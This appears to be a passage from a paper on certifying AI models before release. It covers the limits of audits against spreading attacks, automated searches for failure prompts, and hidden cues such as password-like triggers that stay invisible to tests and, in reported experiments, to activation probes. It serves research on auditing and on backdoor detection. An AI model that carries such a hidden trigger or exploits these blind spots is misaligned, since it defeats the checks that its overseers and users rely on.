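Hostile use remains largely unsolved. Levy and Perl exclude it and certify only against random variation. A sealed audit includes attacks, but only at their current rate. If one conversation in 10,000 uses an attack that always works, the attack adds 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, well within the limit. If the attack spreads online and one conversation in 100 uses it, the failure rate rises to about 1% without any change to the model. deVadoss lists a related open problem, which is that the system's own behavior may change how people use it after the audit.

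Auditors can search for weaknesses directly. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), for example, describes an automated search for prompts on which a model passes about half the time. Such a search can find failures that random questions miss, but the model's failure rate on those prompts doesn't estimate its failure rate in normal use. A certificate should therefore report the search separately, with how much effort went into it and which settings it covered.

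Hidden cues limit statistical certificates more firmly. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that two models can give identical outputs on the entire distribution of test inputs and still behave very differently after release. The proof adds a feature that is always zero in the tests. One model ignores it and the other depends on it heavily, so their outputs differ only when the feature is nonzero. A cue such as a password has the same effect if it never appears in the test questions. More tests from that distribution can't reveal the difference, whether the auditor is testing one setting, 36 settings or five fixed models.

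Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying before release that a model has no such faults requires access to its internals. Under the theorem, an auditor who guesses the cue could still find the fault by including the cue in the tests. Inspecting the internals may also fail. In the experiments with altered safety-trained models, the probe had access to the activations and still missed the difference.
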